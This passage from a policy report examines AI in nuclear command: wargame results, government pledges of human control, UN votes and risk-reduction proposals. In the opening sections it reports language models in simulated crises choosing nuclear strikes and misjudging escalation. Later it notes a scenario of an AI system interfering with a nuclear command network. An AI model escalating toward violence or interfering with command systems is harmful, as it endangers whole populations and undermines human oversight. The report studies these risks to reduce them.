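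A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer. Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on crises and also chose nuclear attack most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

A poor recommendation is most dangerous when nobody has time to examine it. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and flood them with information. If leaders are as suggestible as the people in Weiner's surveys, a model that often lists a nuclear threat could influence even a leader who never accepts its first recommendation. But the language models in these games didn't advise anyone, so the games can't show how often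 people would overrule them.

### Whether to escalate, or how far

Among these studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues put people and language models through the same crisis. The people and the models broadly agreed on the overall course but differed more in particular actions, partly because the models had their own tendencies about how much violence was appropriate. This suggests that they differ more over how far to go than over which course to take. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the same is true of nuclear decisions.

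The separate nuclear games don't establish that models are more willing than people to escalate. Some officials chose conventional replies to a Russian strike, and others given the same strike chose nuclear ones. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use ranged from under 2% to 100% depending on the test. The games give somewhat more reason to doubt the models' sense of scale. The models in Payne's games often treated a small nuclear strike as an ordinary step and saw all-out war as the limit. Jensen and colleagues added a sentence to some prompts that mentioned either a tactical or a strategic nuclear strike, and six of the eight models responded much the same way to both. However, their list of responses had only one option for nuclear attack, so a model could not indicate the size of its strike.

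Schneider, who also worked on the 2024 games with Rivera, said "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" (reprinted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*), and added that nobody really knows why. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reached a similar view of the cause after running their own game between two nuclear-armed states. One possible cause is Payne's scoring, which researchers could easily test by rerunning his games without the reward for escalating. If experts played the same version, with replies ranging from holding fire to a single warhead to a full attack, researchers could see whether people and models differ in when they use nuclear weapons or in how many they fire.

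## What governments have promised about human control

None of the language models in those games advised a real leader. Most nuclear-armed governments have promised that people will stay in control if software ever does advise one, but they differ on what people must control. For example, if software recommended a single strike and a president approved it within seconds, whether the government had kept its promise would depend on what it had said people must control.

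The table applies this test to wording that the Arms Control Association has collected. The last three texts are reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom as nuclear-weapon states.

| Text | Key wording | Does it cover warning and advice? | Is a quick approval enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
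| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where "critical" | Arguably not |
| US posture review, October 2022 | The same, for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use | Yes, where "critical" | Arguably not |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes |
| Section 1638, US defense act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No | Yes |
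| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility"; "relevant weapons systems" stay under human control | Probably not | Yes |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No | Yes |
| US report, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Unclear |
| Russian report, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Possibly | Unclear |
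| French report, 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 paper | As in 2022 | As in 2022 |

### Control over the order, or over the advice

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a president who accepts the software's choice has still made that decision. Congress's wording in Section 1638 would keep a machine from carrying out the president's decision on its own. This preserves the launch crews' small chance to refuse, but it does not address who or what shaped the decision. China's stated worry was "unauthorized actions", which does not cover a president's hurried approval. India's phrase is broad enough to include decisions about alert levels, but not the advice behind them.

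The word "informing" in the 2022 texts extends the promise to steps taken before the president decides. Choosing which strike to put before the president is surely critical to informing him, so the three governments would break their promise if software alone made that choice. They would keep it if an officer checked the recommendation first, no matter how quickly the president then decided.

It is unclear how much of the warning process the word covers. American warning computers already issue alerts without a person's approval, so on the strictest reading the United States was already breaking its promise at the time. It presumably meant something looser. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, as Daryl Kimball reported in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI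 and Nuclear War* (2026). Two months later the United States repeated its promise to the NPT conference. American officials evidently see no conflict between the promise and this use of AI, though the commander was describing the command's work in general rather than nuclear warning specifically.

In May 2026, the Trump administration added "in all cases" to the 2022 wording but dropped the reference to all critical actions. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions, which could mean a person at every stage or one person somewhere in the process. A president's quick approval of the only option on the screen might not meet the Pentagon's 2012 definition, because the president would have authorized the targets but hardly selected them. But the Pentagon wrote that definition for weapon systems and their operators, and nobody has said that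 it applies to presidents.

Russia's use of "judgment" is one of the few references in these texts to the quality of a person's thinking. Pakistan has gone a little further by supporting "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It has not defined "meaningful", though approval given within a few seconds seems unlikely to qualify.

The American statements are some evidence of intent, because two administrations that agreed on little else made nearly the same promise. They are weaker evidence of practice, since a government can make such a statement without changing any equipment or procedure. They are also compatible with nearly all the nuclear arrangements described earlier. A president can launch on warning, a general can hold predelegated authority, and officers in Perimeter's bunker can decide whether to launch, without breaking a promise of human control. The Russian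 report's mention of "strict oversight" by the highest leadership fits Perimeter less well, because the system passes on launch authority only when the leadership has stopped answering.

### Human control without a smaller option

A president can have full control over a nuclear launch and still have only two choices, launching everything or launching nothing. None of the promises in the table commits a government to prepare a smaller response, show one to the president, or list holding fire as an option alongside the strikes. The American posture review comes closest because it includes the word "terminate", and stopping a nuclear attack partway would make it smaller. But it commits the government only to having people take part in that decision.

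Governments set the size of their nuclear options in targeting policy rather than in statements on AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, who wants "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a war between great powers. This is a stronger sign than any of the AI statements that a president would have a smaller response available. But Colby wants these options in order to gain an advantage in such a war, and an option designed for that purpose may be a poor one after a doubtful warning.

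### The votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went beyond any of these national promises. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including warning. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A strike recommendation that nobody requested might count as initiating a decision, so the quick approval could fail this standard too.

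Mexico proposed the resolution, which passed in committee by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained. If that term covers all nine nuclear-armed countries, the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

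After promising human control over "informing and executing", the United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution on nuclear command that demanded it. The vote does not show that they plan to give up human control, but whatever their objections, they want to keep the right to decide what their promise means. The American delegation said a companion resolution on military AI risked creating a "global governance regime", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* presents the nuclear vote as part of the same outlook. Britain and France neither opposed the companion resolution nor abstained on it, so they probably objected to something in the nuclear one. That may have been the request to publish and report on their policies, or the statement that only eliminating nuclear weapons gives an absolute guarantee against their use.

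Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the states that most want stricter language have no nuclear weapons. According to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control at a December 2026 conference that none of the nine nuclear-armed countries attended.

### What three leaders left out in Shenzhen

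The NPT conference ended without an agreed document, and the more active diplomacy of late 2026 was between leaders. After a September summit, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents and regular talks on AI, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangement includes no enforcement or verification.

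The channel might still help someone reject a warning. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that a group of American and Chinese experts described an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves one government minutes to judge whether the other has attacked. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders. A bare denial would be weak evidence, because a government that had attacked would deny it too. Technical records that the other side could check would be stronger evidence, but both governments would have to agree beforehand to share them.

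In November, Chinese, Russian and American officials were discussing an agreement on controlling AI in the nuclear sphere, according to unnamed sources cited by the South China Morning Post and relayed in Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI or human control. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply.

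Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work. The reported agreement covers far more decisions than the one between Biden and Xi, but it requires less of the person, since someone who approves the software's choice within seconds is still involved.

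Perry World House thinks governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions. That may be right, because no government says it wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But if officials tried to write such an agreement before Shenzhen, they produced no text.

### No shared definition and no inspection

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that each country has its own idea of human control. One may mean a human in the loop, and another a human on the loop. Governments also haven't said which actions are "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision. The meaning of "nuclear command, control and communications" varies too. Su and colleagues report that the Chinese use the term mainly for the software in command systems, while the American definition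 extends to planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. China and the United States could therefore sign the same statement about it and commit to different things.

Russia opposes putting the terms "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and several others into international agreements. In a 2024 comment to the United Nations, it argued that international law does not define them clearly. Russia is right about this, and Pakistan's use of "meaningful" illustrates the problem. But the objection also suits Russia, because the terms it rejects would require more of the person than being present. The term "decisive role" in Russia's own report has no legal definition either.

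A definition of human control would not let one government check whether another was complying, because compliance depends mostly on software and procedure. An inspector who read the code would learn how to deceive the system, and the government being inspected could install a different version after the inspector left.

### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that governments agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a set level, for example one in ten million a year, rather than prescribe where humans take part in the process. Their model is civil nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that accidents should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, and it has since given designers more freedom in how they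 meet such goals.

Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows one initial error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system produces false threat data once in ten years. Backup systems miss 1% of these errors, officers miss 20% of what remains, and leaders launch on 10% of the warnings that reach them. The yearly risk is then:

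0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00002

The risk is one in 50,000, or 200 times the ceiling. If the backup systems share a fault with the AI and miss half of its errors, the risk rises to one in 1,000.

Engineers can use the calculation to see which safeguard matters most, but nobody could confirm that a system met the ceiling. By the rule used earlier for false alarms, confirming it would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Reactor engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but the chance that a president launches on a false warning is mostly guesswork. If Barrett and colleagues' median estimate is right, the risk was about 90,000 times the ceiling before anyone added modern AI. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a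 promise of human control guarantees by itself.

Their more modest goal, that AI should not raise the risk of nuclear war, is easier to work with. If a new tool doubles the number of false warnings but halves the share that officers fail to recognize as false, the two effects cancel out whatever the president would do. But a government could claim to meet any limit on accidents with software so reliable that it no longer needed people, so the limit has to supplement the promise of human control instead of replacing it.

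### Testing AI before it enters the system

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency assess each AI tool before it is used in nuclear command. They would measure how often it invents information, attack it as a hacker would, and watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. Pentagon offices with AI expertise would also join the council that oversees the nuclear arsenal.

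This is more practical than a numerical ceiling because testers can observe an operator accepting a bad recommendation. The main objection is that the Pentagon would judge its own programs, and the memo does not set a result that would keep a tool out. The results would also be secret, so they could help protect an American president from bad software but would not reassure Russia or China. Software changes often and the American system has more than 200 components, so testing every update would delay useful repairs as well as dangerous additions.

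### Limits on AI in early warning

A government could keep machine learning out of warning systems altogether. Officers would then not have to judge output that nobody can explain, but they would lose whatever the tools do well. How much they would lose depends on whether the software catches false tracks that officers miss. A ban could also leave a country without warning of a real attack. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a stealthy strike is one reason governments want more automation.

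Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, would allow AI in warning systems under certain conditions. Officials could always check its conclusions against independent sources, the system would still work with the AI switched off, and several programs trained on different data might check one another. He also wants governments to use the time AI saves to think rather than to launch faster. These conditions are better at preserving an officer's grounds for doubt than a ban is at preserving good warning. But they are expensive, and one faulty sensor could still mislead all the programs.

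### A minimum time, and practice in refusing

Setting a minimum time between the president's briefing and his order would directly rule out approval within seconds. A two-minute minimum would fit into Blair's timeline of a Russian attack. A ten-minute minimum would keep the silo missiles from leaving until between minutes 25 and 30, when the first Russian warheads would be landing, so it comes close to giving up launch on warning. Against submarine missiles fired from nearby, even two minutes might be too long. An enemy who knew of the delay could plan around it, and a president who believed the attack was real could probably waive the rule. The delay also wouldn't guarantee that the president used the time to think. The rule would help most when no attack is under way and somebody is rushing the president for no military reason.

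Governments could drill crews in rejecting machine output without a treaty or inspections. The cockpit experiments and the Patriot shootdowns both suggest that such drills would help. Crews might learn to reject everything, so instructors would have to mix in simulated attacks and score the ones that crews miss. Warning officers are also easier to drill than presidents. An exercise for presidents and their advisers could test whether anyone asks for a smaller strike that planners have already prepared when the software recommends only a large one.
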